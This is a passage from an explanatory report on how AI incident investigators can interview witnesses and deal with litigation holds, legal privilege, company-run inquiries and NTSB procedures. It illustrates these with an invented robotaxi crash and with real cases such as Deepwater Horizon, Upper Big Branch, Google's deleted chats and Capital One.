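6. Ask what an ordinary shift is like, what was different that evening, and whether anything similar had happened before. The last question should bring out the two earlier near misses.
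7. Go back to her after reading the logs. OSHA expects investigators to interview some people again as information comes in, and to go as high as senior management. Any group discussion should come after the individual interviews, because people in a group tend to agree with the strongest voice.

OSHA says that when a temporary worker is involved in an incident, the staffing agency and the host company should both investigate. In the taxi case, an investigator who talks only to the taxi company could miss the contractor's response-time targets.

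The two guides differ somewhat on blame. OSHA tells employers to look for failures in their safety programmes instead of in workers' behaviour. CSRA's research found that a strict no-blame approach can make interviewers avoid asking what the worker did, and so leave a gap in the account. CSRA seems right, because the investigator needs to know how long the operator looked at the image before she answered, and can ask without suggesting that she was careless. CSRA also warns against promising no consequences, which an interviewer usually can't guarantee.

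The same caution applies to secrecy. The Forest Service has its investigators tell witnesses that they cannot assure the confidentiality of a statement. An opening for a voluntary interview might go like this:

> I am investigating the crash for [agency or company]. I want to find out how it happened and how to stop it happening again. Your account will go to [names], and your employer [will / will not] see it. I can't promise it will stay confidential or that it will have no consequences. You may have your own lawyer or other representative with you, and you can stop at any time. Please start at the beginning of your shift and tell me everything you remember, even if it seems unimportant. I won't interrupt.

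### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico at about 10 p.m. on April 20, 2010, and 11 of its crew of 126 died. Transocean owned the rig and leased it to the oil company BP. A supply boat picked up survivors, but they did not reach land for about 27 hours, according to Transocean, or about 28, according to Christopher Choy, a 23-year-old labourer who survived.

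Choy described the wait in KPBS's *Blast Survivors Kept Isolated On Gulf For Hours* (2010). Coast Guard officers came aboard, and someone gathered the men in the galley, handed out witness statements and told them, "Nobody's getting off here until we get one from everybody." Most filled in the form, but Choy refused because it mentioned being used as evidence in court. He thought the man who gave it to him had said he was a BP lawyer, though BP says it had no lawyers or investigators on board. The Coast Guard acknowledged that it had kept the men on the water partly to get statements, and told PBS NewsHour that the law required the statements (*Oil Rig Worker Shares Tale of Survival, Fear, Legal Tangles*, 2010).

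The Coast Guard took its accounts early, but it took them in a shared room, from exhausted men who had not been able to phone their families and had already had hours to talk to each other. Investigators can keep witnesses apart from each other and still let them contact their families. At least one witness was also unsure who was questioning him, which a proper introduction would have prevented.

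At a hotel near New Orleans, Transocean's representatives gave the survivors a second form, with spaces for their name and where they had been when the evacuation began. According to KPBS's *Rig Survivors Felt Coerced To Sign Waivers* (2010), it ended with two statements to initial if they agreed. One was "I was not a witness to the incident requiring the evacuation", followed by a denial of any first-hand knowledge. The other was "I was not injured as a result of the incident or evacuation."

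Accounts differ on how free the men were to refuse. A lawyer for ten of the workers said in Claims Journal's *Oil Rig Workers Were Asked to Sign Waivers, Say Lawyers* (2010) that they had to sign before they could go home. Transocean replied in MarineLink's *Transocean On Post-Explosion Treatment of Crew* (2010) that the Coast Guard had made all the decisions on the boat and that the form was voluntary. The company said it had first offered the men medical care, a room or the chance to leave, and that some took the form away and returned it more than a week later. Both sides may be partly right, because an optional form can look compulsory to someone who, like Choy, has been up for almost 40 hours.

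Choy initialled the statement that he was not injured. He later needed treatment for nightmares and flashbacks, and his lawyer asked Transocean to pay his medical expenses. The company's lawyers replied that they were surprised by the claim, and attached his form. Robert Anderson, a law professor at Pepperdine University, expected courts to be very sceptical of a form signed just after a rescue at sea. Jeff Rensberger, a professor at the South Texas College of Law, pointed out that the form did not waive any right to sue, and that a company might have a good medical reason to ask whether someone was hurt before sending him home.

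The statement about not being a witness matters more to an investigation. Lawyers told TPMmuckraker (2010) that companies often use these forms to attack the credibility of witnesses in lawsuits over who caused an accident. A survivor who initials the statement at the hotel and remembers something useful a month later will have to explain the contradiction. Choy himself had seen flames coming out of the derrick and noticed that nobody was at the fire stations.

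People can answer the form honestly without revealing everything they know. Someone who slept through the explosion could truthfully initial it and still know about weeks of trouble with the equipment. An AI company could make the same mistake by asking workers to tick a box marked "I observed no malfunction" at the end of a shift. It would be better to keep the medical check separate and ask everyone an open question about what they saw, heard or knew, including anything from before the day of the accident.

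The presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling also looked at earlier warnings. It recommended more detailed reporting of near misses and asked Congress to give offshore workers the whistleblower protection that workers in comparable settings already had.

### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, fifteen days before the rig exploded, a coal-dust explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) and the state investigated together, and an independent panel appointed by the governor took part in nearly all the interviews. The interviews began on May 10, five weeks after the explosion. *Upper Big Branch*, the panel's report (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), puts their number at more than 300.

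MSHA held the interviews in private. The United Mine Workers went to court to demand public hearings, which Massey had also called for. The West Virginia Record reported the union's argument that MSHA had a conflict of interest because its own conduct might have contributed to the disaster. The court sided with MSHA, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Court rules in favor of MSHA in UMWA challenge to public hearings*.

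At the start of an interview, MSHA told those present that investigators would keep statements confidential until their official release. In May 2011, after giving the families a few days to read the transcripts, the agency began publishing them under the witnesses' names (MSHA, *Upper Big Branch Accident Investigation Interviews*, 2011). The union complained that Massey's representatives had sat in on some interviews while the miners' representatives had to stay outside. McAteer and colleagues recommended that anyone willing to talk have the right to do so without the company's presence, involvement or knowledge.

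Eighteen managers and other company officials declined to be interviewed, including Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, and its head of safety, Elizabeth Chamberlin. Federal law let MSHA issue subpoenas for a public hearing but not for its private interviews, so the state issued the interview subpoenas. Ward (2010) reported in *Massey Managers Sue To Block Disaster Interviews* that Chamberlin and five other managers sued, arguing that the state was misusing its power to help the federal agency. Seventeen of the eighteen invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to testify against themselves, though one of them later agreed to a voluntary interview. The remaining official's lawyer called the subpoena unlawful.

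MSHA still determined the likely causes, using interviews with 269 people, some 88,000 pages of documents and thousands of pieces of physical evidence. Tests on a cutting machine could show that it had worn bits and missing water sprays, but not what senior managers knew about these faults or why they let the machine run. An AI incident may have only three or four witnesses, so a single refusal could leave a much larger gap.

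Intimidation had silenced many miners long before the explosion. In about four years, MSHA's anonymous hotline had not received one complaint about conditions underground at the mine. Miners testified that they were reluctant to use Massey's own complaint line for fear of retaliation. The foreman Brian Collins stopped his crew for about an hour because there was not enough air. He told investigators that a company vice president then suspended him for three days for "poor work performance".

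According to McAteer and colleagues, Massey also gave some miners higher pay and bonuses if they signed contracts to stay three years. If they left early, or if the company dismissed them for poor performance, they had to repay the extra money, including the part that had gone in tax. A miner who complained and lost his job could end up in debt to his employer, even though the agreements did not mention secrecy.

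The law requires mines to list every hazard in an examination book that is open to miners and inspectors, but Massey recorded some hazards only in its internal production and maintenance books. The internal entry for March 1, 2010, recorded that the crew had removed sixteen water sprays, which help prevent fires, from the cutting machine and run it that way for the rest of the shift. The official book showed nothing of consequence for that day. Managers also told section bosses to write only "downtime" when they stopped work over a danger.

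In another case, a foreman had filled in false gas readings. Data from his hand-held detector showed that he had not switched it on.

The governor's panel is openly hostile to Massey. It also criticized MSHA for failing to use all its powers, which gave MSHA a reason to stress what the company had hidden. But both reports describe the intimidation, and the duplicate books are physical evidence. An investigator who asks an AI company for "the incident log" may likewise get only the official record, so it helps to ask each witness where else people write things down. The operator in the invented example would probably mention the group chat.

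### Private interviews and whose lawyer is in the room

In the US, inspectors from the workplace-safety agency OSHA can question any employee in private, which partly addresses this problem. SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, says these interviews are confidential and the law forbids employers to punish anyone for taking part. It adds that employers often don't tell their staff about these rights. The power to hold private interviews would probably not have helped after the taxi crash, since the cyclist was not working for either company.

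A witness can have someone with her in a private interview, but it is important that she chooses the person. MSHA told the Upper Big Branch witnesses that they could have a personal attorney present, and OSHA's guide suggests that employers let workers bring a representative, such as someone from their union.

Suppose the taxi company's lawyer offers to also represent the operator for free. The company's best defence may be that it had a trained person check the car's path, and she approved it too quickly. Her best defence is that the image came late and the contractor was timing her answers. One lawyer can't argue both, so under the ethics rules in most US states, he may represent both clients only if he reasonably believes he can represent each of them properly and both give informed consent in writing. In some cases even consent is not enough. Joint clients also usually can't expect their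 lawyer to keep what one says about the case secret from the other, so he could tell the company what she said about the response-time targets. If the company's lawyer doesn't represent her, he should tell her so before asking her anything.

It would be fairer for the company to pay for a separate lawyer whom the worker chooses and who owes loyalty only to her. At the start of an interview, the investigator can ask every lawyer present whom they represent and who is paying them, and record the answers.

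Companies have good reasons to want counsel involved. A manager's statement may count as the company's own, and SHRM warns that inaccurate or confusing answers can lead to fines or criminal liability. Fisher Phillips' *Preparing for an OSHA Interview Under the Current Administration* (2016) argues that aggressive interviews had left employees and employers feeling helpless. The firm advises employers, so it has an interest in saying this, but CSRA's guide also says that a frightened witness is a poor source. A lawyer can reasonably explain the procedure to a witness and tell her to be truthful and avoid guessing, but should not supply her with facts or phrases.

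The accused worker may need a lawyer even more. A criminal investigation ran alongside the safety investigation at Upper Big Branch, and a foreman who had invented gas readings would have been foolish to discuss them without legal advice. Investigators should not treat a refusal to talk as proof of guilt. They can sometimes ask for less, such as how the equipment normally worked but not what the witness did that day.

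### Signs that someone has shaped an account

Honest witnesses often agree on the facts but rarely choose the same words. If three operators all say the image was "within normal parameters", the investigator should ask each one where the phrase came from. It may have come from a lawyer, a pre-printed form or the group chat, or from the training manual, in which case the shared wording means little. The investigator can also ask them to describe the image without using the phrase.

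When asked what people actually do, some witnesses recite the rule. Hughie Stover, the security chief at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine, told investigators that the company forbade guards to warn people at the mine when inspectors arrived. Evidence at his trial showed that he had ordered guards to give such warnings, and a jury convicted him of making false statements. "What did you do the last time an inspector came?" is a better question than "Were you allowed to warn people?" because it is harder to answer a question about a particular occasion with a policy.

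Gaps in the list of witnesses are easier to check. The investigator can compare the people the company has offered for interview with the rota, the login records and the contractor's payroll. At Upper Big Branch, managers did not tell miners about conditions in parts of the mine where those miners didn't work, so interviews with one crew would have missed much. In the taxi case, the contractor might offer only the operator and her shift lead. The investigator would then not hear from people who worked with the late image on other evenings, or from anyone who has since left.

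An investigator should also worry if nobody mentions an earlier fault. Inspectors issued 515 citations at Upper Big Branch in 2009 alone, yet the mine's four years without a complaint looked like a good record. A witness may have nothing to report because she is new or because the system worked well, and the logs can help the investigator check. If they show cars braking hard just after an operator approved a path, but every operator says there was never any trouble, the investigator should interview the operators again, separately and with nobody from either company in the room.

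## Litigation holds and inquiries run by company lawyers

Before an outside investigator reaches the hypothetical remote-assistance operator, the taxi company's lawyers will probably have sent her a litigation hold, which tells her to keep records, and interviewed her for their own inquiry. Neither step by itself forbids her to tell an investigator what happened, but she could easily think it does.

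### What a litigation hold requires

Under US law, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. After a taxi hits a cyclist, that duty begins the same evening. The company's lawyers work out who has relevant records, send those people a notice to keep them, and get technical staff to switch off automatic deletion. Here, the hold should cover the camera images as they reached the operator's screen, the length of the queue, the operator's response times, her two earlier reports and the shift's group chat. The contractor has much of this, so it needs its own hold. An investigator can send both companies a list of these records, since the lawyers may not know some of them exist.

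If a company loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, a federal court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as deciding the case against the company, require a finding that it meant to keep the evidence from its opponent.

A litigation hold applies only to records. It doesn't oblige anyone to ask an operator what she remembers, so the company can comply fully while she forgets the details.

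Lawyers may also use the notice to tell employees not to discuss the incident or write anything new about it. Limiting discussion is reasonable because colleagues can adopt each other's mistakes about what happened. The lawyers also want to avoid careless remarks that the other side could quote. The American Bar Association's model ethics rules, which most states have adopted in some form, let a lawyer ask a client's employees not to volunteer information to another party if the lawyer reasonably believes that staying silent won't hurt the employees. The taxi company's lawyer would struggle to meet that condition if the company planned to blame the operator. Even if the lawyer could make the request, it would not excuse the operator from answering a subpoena.

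The instruction not to write things down does more damage to an investigation. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a study of how companies respond to cyberattacks, found that lawyers generally discouraged investigators from putting preliminary findings in emails or any other written form, for fear that opponents in a lawsuit would obtain them. A witness who follows the same advice will not make the dated notes that could best preserve her memory. When all these instructions arrive in one email from the legal department, she can't easily tell which are legal duties and which are company preferences.

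A clearer notice might read:

> Please keep everything you have about [the incident], including chat messages, personal notes and anything on your own phone. Do not delete or change any of it. Until an investigator has interviewed you, please don't compare memories of the incident with other witnesses. You may still talk with colleagues about safety, pay and other working conditions. This notice does not stop you from speaking to a government agency, a safety investigator or your own lawyer, and you don't need our permission to do so. You may write down what you remember. If you do, date your notes and keep them, because a court could order you to hand them over.

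Many company lawyers would want to delete the last two sentences. They reasonably worry that a tired witness may write something inaccurate that the company then has to explain in court. But an investigator can check a dated note against the logs. Without the note, the investigator may have only what the witness remembers several weeks later.

### Google's deleted chats

A hold also fails if nobody checks that people follow it. In the lawsuits over Google's app store, about 360 employees were under a hold, according to Winston & Strawn's *Ephemeral Messaging and Permanent Consequences*. Google's internal chat had a "history" setting that employees controlled. When it was off, the system deleted messages after 24 hours, according to a Justice Department brief in a separate case. Google could have preserved the chats of everyone under the hold, but it let each employee decide what to keep.

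Google instructed staff in writing to turn chat history on when they discussed a subject named in a hold. Sidley's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* reports that Google never checked whether they did and that some kept it off after receiving the hold notice. In March 2023 Judge James Donato ruled that Google had intentionally destroyed chat evidence and ordered it to pay sanctions, according to Reuters' *US court sanctions Google for deleting evidence in antitrust cases* (2023). That December, at the end of the trial in one of the cases, he told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case.

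Two other judges criticized Google but did not sanction it. PYMNTS reports that the government asked for a similar inference in the internet search case. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was surprised at how hard Google tried not to leave written evidence for regulators and opponents in court. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who heard the online advertising case, wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* reports that she found them unnecessary because the government had already won on the evidence it had.

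Edelman's critical collection of these rulings, *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitting that he had marked emails as privileged only to show that they were confidential. Such a label doesn't make an email privileged, so an investigator who finds an email marked this way should ask which lawyer was giving advice and about what.

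These cases concerned competition law, but frontline staff are also likely to use chat to describe how they actually work. If the operator's shift ever joked about counting to three, the joke would be in the group chat, and a 24-hour deletion setting would erase it before most investigators had started making calls. Investigators should therefore ask on the first day how long each chat system keeps messages and who can change that setting.

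### How a privileged inquiry works

The company's lawyers need to know what happened before they can advise it. In the United States two rules protect their work. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A typical inquiry uses both:

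1. The company hires an outside law firm and records that it wants legal advice and expects to be sued.
2. The law firm hires the engineers who will examine the system, or signs a joint contract with them and the company. This helps the company argue that the engineers are assisting the lawyers. It would have a weaker argument if its safety team had hired them.
3. A lawyer interviews the staff and opens with what lawyers call an Upjohn warning.
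4. The lawyers take notes, often a summary that includes their own impressions, because courts protect a lawyer's thinking more strongly than a transcript. The operator has no right to a copy and may never get a chance to correct it.
5. The lawyers report to the company, sometimes only aloud. The company can later publish the findings, as the robotaxi company Cruise did with its law firm's report on a 2023 crash, or keep them private.

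In the taxi case, the warning might go like this:

> I am a lawyer for the taxi company, and I don't represent you. Our conversation is privileged, but the privilege belongs to the company. It can share what you tell me with others, including the government, without your agreement. Please keep this conversation confidential. You are free to talk to other people about the facts of what happened.

Lawyers should keep the last sentence, because without it a witness who has just heard the words "privileged" and "confidential" may reasonably conclude that she can't discuss the crash at all. A model warning that an American Bar Association working group proposed in 2009 makes the same distinction between the facts and the interview.

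### Why the facts stay open

The warning takes its name from *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, a 1981 Supreme Court case. Lawyers for Upjohn, a drug company, had sent managers questionnaires about payments to foreign officials and then interviewed some of them. The tax authorities demanded the answers. The Court held that privilege protected what employees told the lawyers but not the underlying facts. The government could still question the same people, and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

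The operator can therefore tell an investigator everything she saw, even if she has already told a company lawyer the same thing. The table covers only privilege, and her NDA may raise separate problems.

| An investigator asks | Does privilege stop her from answering? |
|---|---|
| When did the right-hand image reach your screen? | No. This is a fact she observed. |
| What did you tell your shift lead about earlier delays? | No. She reported a fault in the ordinary course of her work. |
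| What did you tell the company's lawyer about the delays? | Yes, unless the company gives up the privilege. |
| What did the lawyer think caused the crash? | Yes, unless the company gives up the protection. |

In practice the parties can argue over almost every question, as they did in a recent case about FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The company hired two law firms to investigate after prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a bribery scheme that implicated the company. Investors who sued FirstEnergy wanted the firms' documents and demanded that its witnesses "answer all questions" about the inquiries, according to Mondaq's *Thumbs Up for Upjohn*. The trial court agreed, but in October 2025 the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed the order to hand over the documents. Within days, the investors complained that FirstEnergy was misreading the ruling and holding up depositions,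 Law360's *In re* reports. The company asked the court to clarify that the investors couldn't question its directors, officers and employees about the inquiries.

The investors could at least ask a judge to settle the argument. If a company lawyer objects during a voluntary interview, the investigator can rephrase the question to cover what the witness saw, heard or did at work, but not the lawyers' inquiry.

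The rule also leaves a gap. If the lawyer interviews the operator the next morning and the safety investigator reaches her five weeks later, the lawyer's notes will contain the fresher account, even if she tells both of them the same facts as well as she can. A court can order a party to hand over work product if the opponent has a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, note that people suing over data breaches can rarely show this, because the underlying logs are available to them. Nothing similar can replace a faded memory, so the argument for disclosure should be stronger for testimony. But courts are particularly reluctant to release a lawyer's notes of what a witness said, so a safety investigator would do better to interview the witness early.

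### Orders to keep the inquiry secret

Some companies go further than the Upjohn warning and make witnesses promise silence. KBR, the Houston engineering firm, had witnesses in certain internal investigations sign a confidentiality statement. Under it, they could not discuss the interview or its subject matter without the legal department's approval, and could lose their jobs if they did. Because the ban covered the subject matter, it applied even to the underlying facts, which privilege does not protect.

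In April 2015 the SEC found that the statement violated Rule 21F-17, which bans impeding reports to SEC staff. The agency knew of no case in which KBR had enforced the statement or an employee had stayed silent because of it, but the threat in the wording was enough to violate the rule. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. It also added a sentence telling employees that they could report possible violations to government agencies without permission, and agreed to contact US employees who had signed the old version.

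The KBR order helps witnesses who have something to tell the SEC. For wider protection, US employees must rely on the National Labor Relations Board, which has changed its position on confidentiality in employers' investigations several times. In 2015 it expected employers to justify secrecy in each investigation. In 2019 it allowed blanket confidentiality rules that lasted only as long as the investigation was open. Its *Stericycle* decision of August 2023 ended that automatic approval. Under *Stericycle*, a rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as limiting the right to act with colleagues over working conditions. The employer can defend the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule would not.

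Under *Stericycle*, a request to keep quiet until the interviews finish on Friday is much easier to defend than a permanent ban. Supervisors and genuine contractors are not protected. The Board's approach has tended to follow the party that appointed its majority, so anyone relying on *Stericycle* should check that it still stands.

### What lawyers changed after cyberattacks

The most detailed evidence on lawyer-run technical inquiries comes from cybersecurity. Two papers, one by Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods and the other by Woods and colleagues, draw on the same 69 interviews, conducted between 2020 and 2022, so they are one body of evidence. The interviewees included 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people who worked in insurance.

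A company with cyber insurance is supposed to call its insurer's emergency line after an attack, and a law firm typically answers. The firm then helps choose the technical investigators, who depend on it for future work. One investigator told researchers that the lawyer was "the most important client".

Lawyers' control of inquiries affected written reports most. All 23 lawyers in the second round of interviews told Schwarcz and colleagues that they did not always encourage a final report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One lawyer ordered full reports only when an attack had affected nobody. As a result, companies are least likely to have a written account of the incidents they most need to learn from.

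When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it closely. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to describe a server as vulnerable. Many lawyers also kept recommendations out of writing. One explained that a report listing nine repairs becomes evidence against a client who makes only three, if one of the other six would have prevented a later attack.

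The staff who knew the systems best often had little part in the inquiry. Most of the lawyers limited strategic discussions to a few decision makers, and technical employees often had to leave a call once they had supplied the information the lawyers needed. If the taxi company did this, the operator would answer questions about one evening and never hear that the engineers had blamed her reaction time. Unless someone asked her about the late image, she would have no chance to tell them about it.

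The interviewees said that computer-security teams could not point to an outside expert's written advice when they asked for money, or check a year later whether anyone had followed it. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while requests passed through the lawyers. Woods and colleagues found that one of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. One regulator had mostly stopped asking whether a report existed, but often insisted that the company's own technical staff join its lawyers on the call. AI investigators could do the same with engineers and operators.

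Many of the lawyers disputed that clients lost much. They thought spoken advice was enough, and complained that investigators' recommendations were often boilerplate or sales pitches. Early theories can also be wrong. In one case a chief executive blamed the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed the attack had begun before anyone compromised that computer.

The interviews are better evidence of how these practices work than of how common they are. The researchers reached people at most of the law firms and forensic firms that worked regularly with US cyber insurers, but everyone they interviewed had some interest in defending their own profession. Nobody measured whether companies with written reports suffered fewer later attacks. Still, lawyers openly described discouraging reports, so that finding doesn't rest on complaints from the investigators. The loss from not writing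 a report is probably worse when an AI incident investigation depends on human testimony, because server logs may survive but an unrecorded interview can't be re-examined.

Records from before an incident are easier to get. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that privilege rarely covers routine security tests and audits, so it probably doesn't cover an AI company's routine pre-release tests or the operator's two reports either. But some lawyers toned down the findings of security tests and audits, and one told a testing firm to leave a terrible result as a draft, so an investigator should ask for drafts as well as final versions.

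### Capital One and later rulings

Many of the lawyers blamed the courts for the disappearance of written reports, particularly a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One. In 2019 the bank discovered that a hacker had taken the personal data of 100 million customers. It had signed an incident response contract with the forensic firm Mandiant in January of that year, before the breach, according to Hunton's *Forensic Report Deemed Not Privileged*. After the discovery, Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and a new three-way agreement put Mandiant under Debevoise's direction.

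Mandiant's report set out a timeline, the controls that had failed and the repairs the bank should make. A federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that Mandiant would have written a substantially different one if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Capital One had also shared the report with technical staff and managers who could use the findings, and the court counted this against keeping it private.

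One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that he had obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the ruling and went without them in more than 75% afterwards. Other courts have since looked closely at how companies set up and use these inquiries:

- In 2021 a court ordered the law firm Clark Hill, itself the victim of a cyberattack, to hand over a report by investigators whom its lawyers had hired. Wilson Sonsini describes how Clark Hill claimed that a different firm had run a separate inquiry for business purposes. The court found no evidence that the other firm had done any work on the incident.
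- In 2023 the restaurant and hotel company McMenamins had to produce its investigators' report, their contracts and related communications, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins*.
- In 2024 a New Jersey court found that Samsung's wide circulation of a forensic analysis undermined its claim that the experts were only helping its lawyers, as Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) recounts.

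By February 2025, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig were advising companies to assume that privilege would not cover their communications with forensic firms (*Privilege Under Pressure*, Dissent, 2025).

The FirstEnergy ruling later that year favoured companies. The appeals court found that FirstEnergy had begun its inquiries because it expected legal and regulatory action. *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company kept its protection even though it also used the advice for business decisions. It could also share bare conclusions with its auditor. In November the full court declined to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025).

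FirstEnergy did not involve a cyberattack, and the ruling binds federal courts in only four states, not including California, where many AI companies are based. Even in those states, privilege has limits. In *Opinion and Order* (2026), a federal court in Ohio partly granted a request for material from a law firm's investigation for Ohio State University. The Legal Intelligencer's *How ‘FirstEnergy’ Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) predicts that companies will use the ruling to protect forensic reports, and that their opponents will argue that the lawyers did not actually direct the work.

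The practical advice has changed less than the law. Debevoise, which acted for Capital One, still recommended in May 2026 that companies pay investigators from the legal budget and keep repair work separate from the lawyers' investigation. It also warned that sharing a report widely with business and technical teams weakens the claim to protection. An AI company that followed this advice after an incident would have good reason to keep the findings from the people who run the system.

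### The case for privilege

Companies have to be able to ask a lawyer whether they broke the law. Goldstein and Kutcher (2025) argue in *6th Circuit FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* that companies would tell their lawyers less without predictable privilege. The court in FirstEnergy observed that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts" (quoted in Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*). A lawyer who doesn't know about the late camera image can't tell the taxi company to suspend the service or warn a regulator.

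Privilege also helps keep trials fair. If the cyclist's lawyers could collect the company's interview notes, they could use its preparation in place of their own, and the company would have less reason to prepare thoroughly. The cyclist's lawyers can still question the operator under oath and demand the logs.

The argument that privilege encourages candour is stronger for the company than for a frontline witness. The privilege belongs to the company, which can give her words to the police or use them to dismiss her. She may be less candid once a careful lawyer has explained this. The cyber interviews also give some reason to doubt that companies stop looking for problems when privilege is weak. Most interviewees thought companies still tested their security before an attack, when privilege rarely applies, because the benefits outweighed the legal risk. But after an attack, fear of disclosure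 clearly affected what people wrote down, so simply abolishing privilege could leave investigators with even fewer records.

### Separating the safety inquiry from the legal one

A company can instead run two inquiries, in which a safety team finds out what happened and lawyers work out what the company owes. Target did something like this after hackers stole customers' card data in 2013. One investigation served its ordinary business needs, and a separate team informed its lawyers. In 2015 a court largely protected the lawyers' material from disclosure. But Target had a special reason to run two investigations, because the payment-card companies already required an independent one.

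Lawyers disagree on whether companies should run a separate legal investigation. Debevoise calls this an effective way to protect the legal investigation. None of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed endorsed it as a way to strengthen confidentiality, and those who discussed it thought it cost too much. If courts elsewhere follow FirstEnergy, companies will have even less reason to pay for two inquiries, because one run by lawyers may be protected on its own.

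For a safety investigator, the main benefit is a factual inquiry whose results people can read. Clark Hill shows that a company can claim to have one when it has done almost no work. In the taxi case, a real separation would look something like this:

1. The head of safety, not the legal department, starts the factual inquiry and decides whom to interview.
2. A safety interviewer takes the operator's account first and records it. The lawyers receive the recording and put any further questions to her later, so that their questions don't shape her first account.
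3. Both inquiries get the same logs, images and chat messages.
4. The safety team writes a report with a timeline, the contributing causes and recommended repairs. It gives no opinion on whether anyone broke the law. The operators and the contractor can read it and correct it, and outside investigators get a copy.
5. The lawyers write their legal advice in a separate document, which stays privileged.

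The Legal Intelligencer recommends a similar separation on a smaller scale, in which a company that wants to tell its customers about a breach puts the facts in a separate, unprivileged summary and leaves out the legal analysis. But in a 2023 case about American Medical Collection Agency, a medical-debt collector, a court ruled that giving a short analysis to potential opponents had waived work-product protection for the full report. The safety report should therefore be based on the safety team's own work rather than edited from the lawyers' report.

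Separation doesn't remove the legal risk. The cyclist's lawyers could obtain the safety report and ask why the company ignored a recommendation. A federal rule of evidence stops plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but Schwarcz and colleagues point out that it may not cover recommended repairs that the company never made. A company could respond by running a cautious safety inquiry that finds very little. To detect this, an investigator can check whether the report mentions the late image and the response-time targets, and whether the safety team interviewed anyone besides the operator.

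Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law instead. They would create a privilege for the response to a cyber incident, whether or not a lawyer took part, and let companies share the material with insurers and regulators without losing the privilege. In return, companies would have to disclose specified evidence about the attack. For AI, that evidence would need to include earlier warnings from staff as well as logs. Otherwise the injured cyclist could lose access to the safety team's findings and get in exchange only technical records that don't mention the operator's two reports.

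The operator would still face a risk in either inquiry. The company can use what she tells the safety team to discipline her, unless it promises not to. A court could also order the company to hand over the recording. She should hear this before the recording starts and have the chance to speak to her own lawyer.

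## Public investigators and automated-vehicle crashes

Unlike a company's own safety team, public investigators don't answer to the company, and some of them can compel a witness to talk. In the United States, two federal agencies deal with automated-vehicle crashes. The NTSB investigates a few of them in depth. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, learns of most crashes from company reports. After the invented taxi hit the cyclist, the taxi company would have five days to report the crash to NHTSA. The NTSB might never open a case, and then perhaps no federal investigator would speak to the operator.

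### How the NTSB works

The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which the recipients are mostly free to ignore. It cannot fine anyone or order a recall, but it has much stronger powers to collect evidence. Its investigators can inspect vehicles and records and question witnesses. The agency can also subpoena testimony or documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The operator's NDA would not excuse her from answering a subpoena.

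The NTSB's procedures, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), let a witness bring one person of her choice to an interview, who can be a lawyer. That person may advise her but may not answer for her or argue for her employer's interests, and the investigator can remove a representative who does either. This helps when a company lawyer offers to represent the operator for free. The rule doesn't keep her account secret, since the NTSB often puts interview transcripts in the docket, its public file on a crash.

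The NTSB has about 400 employees. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency takes on roughly 2,500 cases a year, about four-fifths of them in aviation. It manages this by borrowing experts. It can admit a manufacturer, an operating company or a state agency as a "party" to the investigation if that organisation has useful expertise. Party experts work in teams under NTSB investigators and help establish the facts. NTSB staff then write the analysis, although parties can submit proposed findings.

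Parties accept several conditions in return:

- They may not send a lawyer, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. A party that does can lose its status, according to the text of the rule at FindLaw.
- Their representatives sign an NTSB form certifying that they are there to assist the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation.
- They give up any claim of privilege, in later lawsuits over the accident, for information they received by taking part.
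- They may not publish what the investigation finds before the NTSB does. The 2014 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations let them pass on to their own organisations what was needed to prevent another accident.

The agency revised these procedures in 2017, for the first time in 20 years, as NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) explains.

Federal law also bars anyone from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The agency applies this to reports that contain the Board's findings on cause, and does not object when lawyers use its investigators' factual reports. The cyclist's lawyers could therefore use the facts the NTSB had gathered about the late camera image, but would have to prove for themselves that it caused the crash.

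This bar on evidence makes it safer for a company to help investigators find the cause of a crash. It protects the operator much less, because it applies only to civil suits and she probably fears a criminal charge more.

### The safety driver and the data in Tempe

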